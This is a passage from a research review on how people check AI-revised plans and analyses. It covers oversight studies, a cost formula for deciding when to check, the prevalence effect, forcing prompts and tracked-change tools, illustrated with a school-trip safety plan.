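In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 employees of a large technology company complete a data analysis with an AI agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps. The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, and they had 30 minutes to work while describing their thinking aloud. Eight counted as experts and twelve as novices, based on their self-rated experience and confidence in data science.

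The task was to build a statistical model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants were told in the instructions that the data didn't show who had left, so they had to invent a stand-in for leaving and predict that.

By default, the agent's approach was circular. For example, if it counted everyone who works long hours as a leaver, then used working hours to predict who will leave, its predictions would be extremely accurate but wouldn't explain why people leave. In the researchers' trials, the agent's default solution appeared to be at least 90% accurate because of this circularity.

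Participants submitted their work as notebooks, documents that combine code, results and commentary. Of the 20 notebooks, 15 included a working model, and 11 of those contained the circular reasoning. None of the 11 participants who made this error noticed it, and four of them were experts. Only two participants, both expert data scientists, showed that they had recognised the problem. At least two of the four sound models therefore came from people who seem to have avoided the flaw without realising it.

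People who delegated more finished more of the task but could explain less of what they had made. The seven participants with the best understanding completed 30% of the required work on average, while the other eleven whom the researchers could score completed 76%. Two novice designers completed everything and scored zero for understanding. One expert data scientist scored 100% for understanding but completed only an eighth of the work.

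The scoring probably exaggerates this trade-off. It left out questions about parts a person hadn't built, and a small, simple model is easier to explain than a large one. The time limit also matters, since the company had given job applicants several days for the same task. People also chose how much to delegate, so those who understood the subject least may have delegated most because they had little alternative.

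The experts who kept control explored the data first, broke the problem into steps and chose the method themselves. The difference was clearest when people reviewed the agent's work.

| How people reviewed the work | People | Experts among them | Work completed | Soundness score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Checked it superficially | 9 | 3 | 79% | 52% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 46% | 53% |
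| Criticised it and gave directions | 4 | 4 | 16% | 62% |

The differences in soundness are small and come from very few people. Even among the eight experts, three scored zero on understanding, including one who handed the work to several agents and ran out of time before reading the result.

Two novices tried to compensate by asking the AI to check its own work. Both notebooks were complete, but neither novice caught the circular reasoning. Seven of the twelve novices also overestimated beforehand how involved they would be in the work, and none underestimated it.

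Participants then did two tasks without AI, about a different analysis of which employees use Microsoft's Copilot assistant. In one, they edited a plan presented as an AI agent's work, with their changes tracked. In the other, they judged a finished notebook and wrote a critique. Ma and colleagues compare the results by job, not by expertise, so we can't tell whether experts did better. Designers asked why the analysis was needed and focused on the visuals. Product managers asked who would read it, while data scientists and engineers looked first at the method.

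How easily people found a flaw depended on its type. Seventy percent noticed that the analysis left out everyone who didn't use Copilot, but nobody noticed that the notebook presented a correlation of −0.005, which is practically zero, as a meaningful negative one. Readers could find the first flaw by thinking about the text, but to find the second they had to check the text against the numbers.

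The session suggests how a novice could miss out on learning, by handing in a complete analysis without finding out how it works. Slowing down may not be enough to prevent this, since one novice spent the session asking the agent sensible questions about the concepts and couldn't recall the details afterwards. A session of this length can't show whether anyone's ability declined.

### Practical wisdom and experience

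Dirk Lindebaum and colleagues theorise about how working from AI output might, over many years, affect "managerial phronesis", the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises their argument, which is based on reasoning about how managers learn rather than on measurements of their judgement.

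The argument starts with a manager who is short of time and asks a model for an answer instead of working through the problem. She gets the answer sooner, but she doesn't question her staff, hear other views or learn from trying things herself. She then has less experience to draw on for the next problem, so she turns to the model again. Lindebaum and colleagues call the result "epistemic de-skilling".

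They think using AI can also strengthen a manager's judgement. She might use a model to challenge her assumptions, and gaps in its explanations might force her to work out her own reasons. They expect this "epistemic up-skilling" mostly where managers must justify their decisions, and they admit that it takes persistent effort.

The first half of the theory is plausible for someone who gets a whole plan from a model. To write the school-trip plan from scratch, a new teacher has to find out who will be with Leila after lunch, and may learn from Mr Osei that she leaves her bag on the coach. A teacher who starts with a complete plan has less reason to ask. But the theory may underestimate how much people learn from the results of their decisions. The teacher still goes on the trip, and will remember a child's allergic reaction no matter who wrote the plan.

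### Lost skill, missed learning or extra gains?

Of the studies here, only the colonoscopy study found that people did worse without AI than they had before they started using it. Their task was spotting growths on a screen, which is very different from judging a plan. The evidence that people learn less when they use AI is also incomplete. Ma's novices finished work they didn't understand, but nobody tested them again later, and the junior patent lawyers who used AI did no worse on average than those who didn't.

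The patent experiment gives some support to a third possibility, that AI mostly helps already skilled people improve further. A trial with law students suggests that beginners can benefit too. In *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, a podcast episode about the trial, Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota explains that students who used AI early in a legal task did better in its later stages, even without AI. AI may have helped them understand the material rather than made them better lawyers in general, but the result still counts against the idea that only experienced people learn from working with AI.

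Asking AI to revise a plan probably poses less risk to learning than asking it to draft one, because the author has already had to think the plan through. But she may get less practice at rereading her own work, which is often when a writer realises that nobody has the second injector. If she comes to expect a revision every time, she may also put less thought into the version she gives the model.

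## When is it right to accept a revision unchecked?

It is right to accept a revision unchecked when the harm a check would prevent doesn't justify the time it takes and the risk of making the text worse. This is often true of minor documents, because models now match or beat skilled people at many tasks and a reviewer can spoil good text. A plan usually needs checking if a single fault could do serious harm, even when such faults are very rare.

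### How good the models are

*GDPval* (2025) describes OpenAI's test of AI models on professional work in 44 occupations, with tasks that take an expert seven hours on average. Experts compare a model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of these comparisons, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, and OpenAI has released stronger models since.

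Tests in single professions give similar results. Barton (2026) reports in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that 12 junior accountants averaged about 37% on simplified, well-defined tasks, mostly taking between half an hour and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, each in under ten minutes. Mercor, the company behind this test, sells data for AI and chose the tasks, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much. Toohey (2026) reports in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds* that 16 law professors answered 40 questions on contract law, then graded a mixture of their colleagues' answers and a model's without knowing the source. They preferred the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons.

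The models in those tests worked from scratch, but models also do well at improving existing work. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reports a test in which models had up to 12 hours to improve working scientific programs. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert's solution on 86 of 100 tasks. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs* (2026), models rewrote emails people had drafted, and the rewrites consistently scored higher than the originals. But other models did the scoring, and they may favour prose like their own.

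How much a model helps also depends on how good the original text is. When Da Silva and colleagues had models edit scientific abstracts, the weakest abstracts rose to about average, but the best ones got worse. An author with a weak plan therefore has more to gain from a revision than an author with a good one.

A model can win most comparisons and still make serious mistakes, because an expert may prefer a well-organised report that contains an error. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026) gives an example from tax work. Anna had moved out of her flat in August 2024 and wanted to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. An AI agent correctly told her that either date would qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which would matter a great deal if the sale fell through.

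Success also varies greatly with the task. The best model scored only 12% on GDPx, a deliberately hard test whose subjects include finance and law (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, *GDPx*, 2026). A teacher can't infer from a good average across 44 occupations that a model will handle allergy arrangements well.

### When reviewers make things worse

A model that makes mistakes may still do better without a human reviewer than with one. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

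For generative AI, the pattern is similar. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, however, the combination fell 0.35 below the better of the two. (Without a few outlying experiments, the gap was 0.20.)

This result supports leaving the model's work alone only if the author knows in advance that the model is better at the task. In some of the experiments, people were better. Picking the winner after seeing the scores also slightly overstates the winner's advantage, because luck helps decide who wins. Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task, although they caution that this comparison doesn't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.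 A teacher could divide the work this way by giving the model the timetable and handling the allergy instructions personally.

People also reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reports that people who disagree with correct AI advice don't adopt it often enough. The students who reviewed suggestions for their own proposals rejected 19% of the sound ones.

Studies suggest that much of the effort people put into editing AI text achieves little. In the experiment that Da Silva and colleagues analysed, editing AI abstracts significantly changed only two of the five measures of writing quality. The abstracts became more concise but less clear about who did what. *Product vs. Process* (2025) found that students learning English worked hard at editing AI text, but most of their editing had little effect on their marks. Texts with more AI-written words scored higher.

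Hazra and colleagues found that careful stylistic edits to AI abstracts improved their chance of acceptance when the editors knew that AI had written them. But these studies mostly measure writing quality, and someone checking a plan can leave the style alone. If the teacher only restores the line about Mr Osei, the plan will be much safer even though a score for its prose will hardly change.

### What checking does to the time saved

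The largest trial of AI in lesson planning found that it saved teachers a useful amount of time. *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* (Roy, Poet and colleagues, 2024) studied 259 science teachers at 68 English secondary schools for ten weeks. Teachers at half the schools used ChatGPT with a guide to using it well, and the others planned without generative AI. The Education Endowment Foundation, a charity that helped fund the trial, reports that ChatGPT cut planning time by 31%. *Using ChatGPT can cut lesson planning by 31%* (Whittaker) puts the saving at 25.3 minutes a week, which implies that weekly planning time fell from about 82 minutes to 56.

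In the trial, an independent panel of teachers also compared lesson materials from the two groups and saw no clear difference in quality. That is encouraging, but Schools Week's *Can ChatGPT help tackle teacher workload?* cautions that the sample was limited. If one lesson in fifty had a serious fault, a small sample could easily contain none of them. The panel also didn't know the pupils, so it couldn't have noticed an activity that was wrong for a particular child.

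The teachers mostly asked ChatGPT for new material, such as questions for pupils, rather than revisions of finished plans. The time they saved also depended on how much they chose to check. If a teacher spent an extra half hour each week comparing ChatGPT's work with the syllabus, the saving would disappear.

Checking can use up most of the time that AI saves on larger tasks too. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's claims about GDPval. OpenAI's announcement said models could do the tasks about 100 times faster than experts, but its paper reported that GPT-5 makes the work at most 1.39 times faster when an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures. This is a good reason to skip checks that aren't worth the time.

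### A rule for deciding

A check is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent exceeds the harm it may do plus the time it takes:

value of a check = *p·d·L* − (1 − *p*)·*f·K* − *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the revision contains a serious fault, *d* is the chance that the check finds it, and *L* is the loss avoided by finding it. The middle term covers revisions that were already sound, where *f* is the chance that the reviewer spoils one and *K* is the resulting loss. *C* is the cost of checking.

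Suppose a model has revised a manager's project proposal. A serious error, such as a deadline her team can't meet, would cost £5,000. Checking the revision would cost £60 of her time, and there is a 5% chance that she would mistakenly undo a good change, which would cost £1,000. The model makes a serious error in one revision in ten in the first column below, and in one in a hundred in the other two.

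| | Weaker model | Better model | Better model, graver fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of a fault (*p*) | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of finding it (*d*) | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Loss from the fault (*L*) | £5,000 | £5,000 | £100,000 |
| Expected loss prevented | £300 | £15 | £300 |
| Expected harm from spoiling | £45 | £49.50 | £49.50 |
| Cost of checking (*C*) | £60 | £60 | £60 |
| Value of the check | £195 | −£94.50 | £190.50 |

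She should check the weaker model's revision but accept the better model's unchecked, because checking it costs £94.50 more than it saves. With the better model, the check breaks even when the loss is £36,500. If the contract has a penalty clause that raises the loss to £100,000, she should check the better model's revision too, even though 99 in 100 are sound.

In the third column, the check finds only 30% of faults, so an expected loss of £700 remains after it (0.01 × 0.7 × £100,000). The cost of the check and the risk of spoiling bring the total to £809.50. If her own version had no such faults and the polish is worth less than £809.50, she should keep her own version, because the check, though worthwhile, doesn't make the revision safe enough to use.

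The numbers are invented, and *d* = 0.6 may be too high. In Biro's simulation with AI-drafted messages, physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the other errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). At *d* = 0.3, the manager's first check would still be worth £45. Having a second model do the check may not help with missing lines. The same paper found that models were poor at noticing omissions in AI-written clinical notes, and none of the five kinds of remedy it tested solved the problem.

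The hardest number to estimate is *p*, the share of drafts that contain an error. After 20 perfect checks with no errors found, *p* could still be as high as 14%, using the usual 95% confidence limit. If the checks find only 60% of errors, it could be as high as 23%. Lijo works out how much evidence a user would need before they could safely stop checking, in a case where a missed error wastes ten hours and finding one takes five minutes on average. In that case, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is that low, the user would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly and find no errors.

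Few authors will have such a record, so they have to guess, and Lijo argues that it is safer to trust a model too little than too much. In the same example, provided the model's error rate is well above that threshold, a person who thinks the model errs ten times less often than it does appears to save about 12 minutes per task. They actually lose 33.5 minutes, because the extra errors take so long to fix later. Someone who thinks the model errs ten times more often than it does loses only about 7 minutes. However, Lijo assumes that checking never makes a good draft worse, so these figures understate the harm of too much suspicion.

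People seem to make a rough version of this calculation already. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the likely benefit. In this account, over-reliance is partly a choice about effort, which could explain why AI explanations often failed to reduce it in earlier experiments. If checking an explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, people have no more reason to check than before.

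An author who reasonably skips a check will accept every harmful change in that revision, so a high over-reliance rate doesn't by itself show poor judgement. But a choice that suits the author may be bad for someone else. Checking takes the teacher ten minutes before the coach leaves, while Leila bears most of the harm if an unchecked revision goes wrong. A teacher who considers only the effects on themselves will check too little.

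### Why better models can make reviewers worse

In the table, the chance of finding a fault fell from 0.6 to 0.3 when the model improved. The exact figures are illustrative, but there is good evidence that people miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

*Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this effect, by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that the effect also occurs in trained radiologists and airport security staff, whose work consists largely of searching for rare things. For example, only three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer in North America are likely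 to have it, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

People who seldom find a target may miss one because they have started to demand stronger evidence before reporting it, or because they are bored. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to attention drifting from the task. Both explanations could apply to an author whose last fifty revisions were fine.

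Obvious remedies have had little success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including making people respond more slowly and having them search in pairs. The only one that worked was mixing in short bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

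Asking more people doesn't necessarily help either. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) combined several people's judgements of the same images. In one study, where only 10% of the images contained a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. The combined judgement did even worse, because a majority vote is wrong when most voters are wrong. For a plan, investigating any fault that a single colleague reports would be safer than waiting for most colleagues to agree.

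In the same experiment, false alarms were less common when targets were rare. If this is also true of text, reviewers of a better model's work will also spoil fewer sound revisions. Lowering *f* from 0.05 to 0.01 in the second column of the table reduces the net cost of the check from £94.50 to £54.90, but the check still isn't worth making.

A better model can also produce better results while making its reviewers worse at catching faults. With the weaker model in the table, the manager misses a fault in 4 of every 100 revisions. With the better one, she does so in fewer than 1 in 100, even though she misses a larger share of the faults that occur. The danger is that she will rely on her check to catch a serious fault that she will probably miss.

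These search experiments didn't involve reading plans, so the effect could be larger or smaller for revisions. One difference is that a rare target is visible in the image, whereas a deleted instruction no longer appears in the revised plan.

### What the rule leaves out

Applying the rule requires an estimate of *p*, and a model's general record is a poor guide to *p* when a plan depends on facts that only the author knows. Tests such as GDPval give the model the material it needs for the task, but the teacher never wrote down that Leila leaves her bag on the coach. A more capable model might ask about such facts, but it can't look them up.

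Authors may also think a plan has been confirmed because the AI's revision agrees with it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses what happens when people treat an AI's recommendation as independent evidence, even though it is based on the same information as their own judgement. All the model's information about this school trip came from the teacher, so a revision stating that staff will carry both injectors gives the teacher no new information about where the injectors are.

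*From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that nothing in an AI-drafted legal document shows what is missing, so the only way to find an omission is to redo the work. This is too pessimistic for a revision, because the author can find what was removed by comparing it with the old version. The argument does apply to gaps that were already in the plan, which a comparison won't reveal, such as missing instructions for calling an ambulance without a phone signal.

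Values are harder to fit into the formula. Somebody has to decide how much risk to Leila is acceptable, and whether to avoid it by making the trip less enjoyable for everyone. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Pakistan for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none would let AI draft the learning objectives. Teachers could check activities against a syllabus, whereas the objectives expressed their own decision about what the lesson was for. One teacher used AI to analyse marks but refused to let a forecast based on them decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital.

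These are teachers' own accounts, not observations of their work, but the division they describe is sensible. An author can leave the wording and layout to a model and still read every line that sets a goal, accepts a risk or makes a promise.

Professionals also have to explain their plans, whoever is legally responsible for them. Leila's parents may ask why Mr Osei is staying with her group, and a colleague may need to know which instructions can change if it rains. The employees who delegated most of a data analysis to AI finished more of it but could explain less. Teachers who read the revision before the trip will be better able to answer such questions, even if they find no faults, and the formula does not include this benefit.

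## Which prompts and displays make people check a revision?

The tools with the best evidence behind them show each change a model proposes, flag new claims and help the writer look them up. In one study, flags and search links nearly doubled the share of wrong edits that people kept out of a text, though more than half still got in. Prompts that make people think before accepting an answer have also reduced over-reliance, but an experiment with AI-written plans didn't show that any prompt worked better than no prompt.

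### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps in a tool that make users think before going on. The idea came to AI from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs", pauses to reconsider a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested whether similar steps would stop people following bad AI advice.

They showed 199 people pictures of meals. For each meal, people had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, but for a quarter of the meals it picked the wrong ingredient to remove. Some people saw its suggestion immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

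- clicking a button to see the suggestion
- choosing first, then seeing the suggestion and having a chance to change their mind
- waiting 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear

The table shows what people did when the AI picked the wrong ingredient.

| | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 49% | n/a |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Forcing designs | 27% | 48% |

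The forcing designs cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others.

Across all the meals, people chose the right ingredient about as often with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Given how often the AI was wrong, these averages imply that people chose correctly about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the AI's suggestion was good. That gap could be chance, but we would expect it if thinking harder also led people to reject some good advice.

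Buçinca and colleagues report that people liked the most effective designs least. People who did best when the AI was wrong tended to trust it less and were less keen to use the system again. But average trust and preference ratings were only slightly lower for the forcing designs, and the differences weren't significant. People did find the forcing designs significantly more complex.

Forcing helped people choose the right ingredient to replace, whether or not they enjoyed demanding thinking. But only those who enjoyed such thinking became significantly better at the whole task, which included finding the best replacement.

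The second design requires people to make a first decision, and someone who has written a plan has already done so. This will help only if she remembers her decisions when she reads the revision. A 30-second wait seems less promising, because people in the experiment could study the meal while they waited, but an author waiting for a revision may check her email instead.

### Questions about an AI's plan

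Ghosh and colleagues tested forcing functions on longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed a model's work on five writing tasks, such as analysing reviews of an app and tidying the minutes of a council meeting. For each task, the model had produced a plan of four to six steps for doing the writing, and a draft that followed the plan.

The researchers seeded an error in three of the five plans. One plan had a wrong step, one lacked a necessary step, and one had irrelevant steps. Participants rated how ready the plan and draft were, completed any forcing function, rated them again and wrote feedback. There were four groups:

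- 45 people named an assumption behind at least one step, either from a short list or in their own words
- 50 people chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed
- 59 people did both
- 60 people just clicked "Proceed"

Ghosh and colleagues defined over-reliance as accepting a plan or draft that contained a deliberately planted error. Over-reliance was lowest among people who named assumptions and highest among those who answered the what-if question. This was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance; the difference between naming assumptions and having no prompt was not significant.

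The abstract makes a stronger claim, that naming assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance without increasing cognitive load". The significant comparison was with the what-if question, though most readers would take the claim to mean a reduction compared with no prompt. The same result could have arisen if the what-if question distracted people and increased their overreliance.

Even that comparison may be less certain than it looks. The published statistics are consistent with a test that treated 285 judgements as independent, although they came from 95 people who each made three. Someone who misses one error may be more likely to miss the next, so these judgements provide less evidence than one judgement from each of 285 people would.

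A second analysis estimated how often people correctly judged whether a plan and draft contained an error. It accounted for repeated judgements and for differences between participants and tasks.

| Group | Adjusted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Named assumptions | 33% |
| Did both | 42% |
| No prompt | 52% |
| Answered the what-if question | 58% |

Taken at face value, one analysis shows that naming assumptions made people worse at judging plans. In the raw results, however, people who named assumptions were the most accurate, and those who answered the what-if question were the least accurate. Ghosh and colleagues call the two analyses consistent, although they give opposite results.

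A likely explanation is that the adjusted analysis accidentally counted mistakes as correct answers. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with seeded errors, where the raw figures show lower accuracy, and reversed scoring would explain both contradictions. But the analysis also gives two *p*-values for the comparison between naming assumptions and no prompt, 0.002 and 0.33. The second is adjusted for the number of comparisons, but that adjustment shouldn't change the result nearly so much. Until the researchers resolve these discrepancies, the adjusted figures aren't good evidence for or against naming assumptions.

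The abstract also states that users found the what-if question more helpful, but the ratings for that question and for naming assumptions did not differ significantly. People rated doing both most helpful. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each prompt, six preferred naming assumptions and four preferred the what-if question.

Prompting people to name assumptions may still be worth trying because it takes little effort. One interviewee had skimmed the AI's draft and didn't know how to start checking it. Because of the prompt, they went back to a step in the plan and noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the source material.

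### Critiques and explanations beside the text

A tool can show a written challenge instead of asking the user a question. Drosos, Sarkar and colleagues call these challenges "provocations" in *It makes you think* (2025). They asked 24 people to shortlist either charities for a grant or films for a family evening, using criteria an AI suggested. Half the participants saw a short critique beside each criterion. For example, a criterion favouring detailed grant proposals might come with a warning that detail doesn't guarantee success.

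In interviews, people said the critiques made them think more critically. They also said a critique's value depended on how urgent and important the task was, how much they knew about it, whether they could act on the critique, and who was responsible for the result. But the critiques had no significant effect on how varied the shortlists were, how often people reflected aloud, how reflective they rated themselves, or how much they trusted the system.

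With only 12 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. It also couldn't measure over-reliance, because no shortlist was right or wrong. Critiques remain a plausible idea, especially since the "Early Draft" label in Atlassian's experiment also invited criticism and seemed to help. (A model that comments without rewriting raises different questions.)

Explanations can have the opposite effect. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. They saw a model's answer alone, with an explanation, with links to sources, or with both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

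| Shown with the answer | Model right | Model wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Source links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and source links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

In Kim's experiment, explanations made people more likely to follow the model whether it was right or wrong. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people treat an explanation as a general sign of competence instead of checking its content. But people in Kim's experiment were less likely to follow a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. One explanation included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by population figures that showed otherwise.

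A model's summary of its own changes is also an explanation. A teacher who reads that the model has "strengthened the safety guidance" may feel reassured without looking at the guidance.

### Links to evidence

In Kim's experiment, source links reduced agreement with wrong answers by 10 points when there was no explanation, but adding an explanation cancelled most of that benefit. People clicked a link only about a quarter of the time.

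Showing people more detailed evidence doesn't necessarily make them edit more. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) asked 26 NASA researchers and engineers to edit two model-written texts about research papers on Mars missions. Participants could ask a chatbot about the papers as they worked. For one text, the chatbot's answers had ordinary source links. For the other, the display split each answer into claims, matched them to evidence and listed relevant claims the answer had left out.

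The detailed display lowered trust in the model from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but people kept about as much of the model's text as they did with ordinary links. The average was 0.75 with the detailed display and 0.73 with ordinary links, on a scale where 1 means no edits. People also found the detailed display harder to use.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues conclude that people became more cautious without changing their behaviour. But their measure counts changed words, so it doesn't distinguish a vital correction from a trivial one. The display also annotated the chatbot's answers rather than the text people were editing, so they had to apply any doubts to that text themselves. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a tool by whether it makes users more suspicious.

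A clear signal can help people tell accurate text from fabricated text. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate summaries about silk, matcha and quantum computing. People who saw one display, which showed how much of a text consisted of verified claims, rated accurate summaries 4.15 points higher than fabricated ones on a ten-point scale. People without any signal couldn't tell them apart. However, the display was idealised, and real fact-checking software makes mistakes.

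Many lines in a plan have no online source to link to. For example, the teacher can't look up online who has Leila's second injector. The best written evidence for these lines is the old plan, so a useful display has to make it easy to compare the old plan with the revision.

### Showing the changes

Tracked changes mark what a revision deletes and inserts. *TreeWriter* (2026), a tool for writing long documents, shows the original text in one column and the marked changes in another. It applies changes only after the author confirms, and it keeps earlier versions that the author can restore.

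Without such a display, the author has to find the changes herself. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 64 office workers and found that most who used a chatbot for editing copied its suggestions into their own text by hand, but 17% said they copied the model's whole version.

The team built an editor called InkSync, in which the model proposes each edit separately, giving the old words, the new words and a label showing whether the edit adds information. The editor marks the change in the text, and the user accepts or dismisses it. If an edit adds information, the editor also warns the user, who can ask for suggested web searches to check it. When the team checked 200 edits by hand, they agreed with the model's label on 97.5% of them.

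In the main test of these warnings, 35 people adapted travel agency emails that the researchers supplied. A hidden instruction made about half of the model's suggested edits factually wrong. Participants first worked without warnings or searches, then did a similar task with them. The share of wrong edits they kept out rose from 23.4% to 43.5%.

With warnings, the share of wrong edits that people accepted fell from about 77% to 56%, a reduction of roughly a quarter. Laban and colleagues describe this as a 44% reduction, but 43.5% is the share of wrong edits that people kept out. Practice may explain some of the drop, since people did the task with warnings second and may already have noticed that the model made mistakes.

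Participants then audited a finished email in a view that highlighted the model's additions. With warnings during editing and an audit afterwards, they prevented or detected 73% of the wrong edits. This is a good reason to check a text again after accepting the changes, when the author is no longer judging edits one at a time.

Checking an edit took 44 seconds on average, which is manageable for a few important claims but not for every line of a long plan. The warnings also flag only additions, so the new sentence about emergency medication would probably get a warning, but the deletion of the line about Mr Osei would not. The deletion would appear as crossed-out text that the teacher could dismiss or accept with one click.

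### What a list of changes misses

Tracked changes work well when a model changes only one word in a sentence, such as "must" to "should", but less well when it rewrites the whole document. A common comparison method finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both versions in the same order and marks everything else as deleted or inserted.

Suppose the model moves the instruction about packed lunches under a new heading, "Supporting Leila". The software may cross out the whole old sentence in one place and mark the new one as an insertion in another, without separately marking the change from "must" to "should". The teacher then has to notice that the two sentences belong together and compare them word by word.

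*Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on revision, contrasts this method with software that matches passages by meaning. Such software could put the two instructions side by side even if the model had moved one of them. But it might also match the line about Mr Osei with the new assurance about medication, because both concern the same subject. The author would still have to notice that the assurance doesn't say who carries the injector.

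A list of changes can also split one decision into several. *From Granular Revision Operations to Meaningful Revision Units* (2026) gives the example of combining two sentences, which software may record as separate deletions and insertions. In the school-trip plan, deleting Mr Osei's line looks like removing a detail, and adding the assurance looks like an improvement. The teacher can see that the model has replaced a named person with a vague promise only by considering the two changes together.

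If the software treats a rewritten paragraph as one change, a single click accepts a weaker instruction along with the better grammar. InkSync avoids this by asking the model for small edits, and it makes sense to ask an ordinary chatbot for the same.

After several rounds of revision, the author should compare the latest version with her original plan. When Laban and colleagues tested models on long series of edits, the models made occasional severe errors that built up. If the first revision drops Mr Osei's line and the teacher compares only the second revision with the third, the comparison won't show that the line is missing.

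### Reviewing the school-trip revision

None of these studies tested a complete routine for reviewing a revised plan, but they give some support to the parts of such a routine. Suppose the teacher has ten minutes before the coach leaves.

Before opening the revision, the teacher rereads the old plan and marks the lines that must stay in. This step is based on the forcing design in which people made their own choice before seeing the AI's. The teacher marks the check on packed lunches and the line about Mr Osei, but not the line about wellington boots.

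The teacher then looks for each marked line in the revision. The instruction about lunches is there, but "must" has become "should", so they change it back. They search for "Osei" and find nothing. Searching for a name takes seconds and works even if the model has moved every paragraph, but it can't show whether the instruction around the name has changed.

Next, the teacher looks for claims that the revision added. One is a promise that emergency medication will be available throughout the visit. Web searches can't confirm this, so the teacher asks Mr Osei, who has the second injector in his rucksack. The teacher replaces the promise with the original line.

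Finally, the teacher looks for assumptions in the part of the plan where a failure would do the most harm. The emergency section relies on staff being able to call an ambulance, but the reserve has no phone signal. The evidence that naming assumptions helps is weak, but here it takes a minute and could lead to the most important correction.

| Old plan | Revision | Final version |
| --- | --- | --- |
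| Staff must check every packed lunch before anyone eats. | Staff should check every packed lunch before anyone eats. | Staff must check every packed lunch before anyone eats. |
| Mr Osei carries the second injector. | Emergency medication will be available throughout the visit. | Mr Osei carries the second injector. |
| Doesn't explain how to call an ambulance | Doesn't explain how to call an ambulance | Use the landline in the reserve office. There is no mobile signal. |
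| Clumsy timetable | Clear timetable | Clear timetable, with times checked against the old one |

If there is time, the teacher can give the final version to Mr Osei for a second check. He may notice that his group will be at the far end of the reserve after lunch, a long way from the office landline.

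## Should the model comment on a plan instead of rewriting it?

The model should probably comment on the parts of a plan where a wrong change could do harm, instead of rewriting them, because a comment leaves the text as it is until the author chooses to change it. In two large tests, comments led more peer reviewers to revise their reviews and reduced clinicians' errors, but people ignored many of the comments, and patients did not clearly recover better. None of the studies below compares commenting with rewriting on the same plans, so the advantage over rewriting is an inference.

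### What each arrangement leaves to the author

| Arrangement | What the author must still think through |
| --- | --- |
| The model drafts the plan from a request | Everything the request left out, including what a good plan would contain |
| The model rewrites the author's plan | Which lines have changed or gone, and whether that matters |
| The model proposes separate edits | Whether each edit is right, and what the edits do together |
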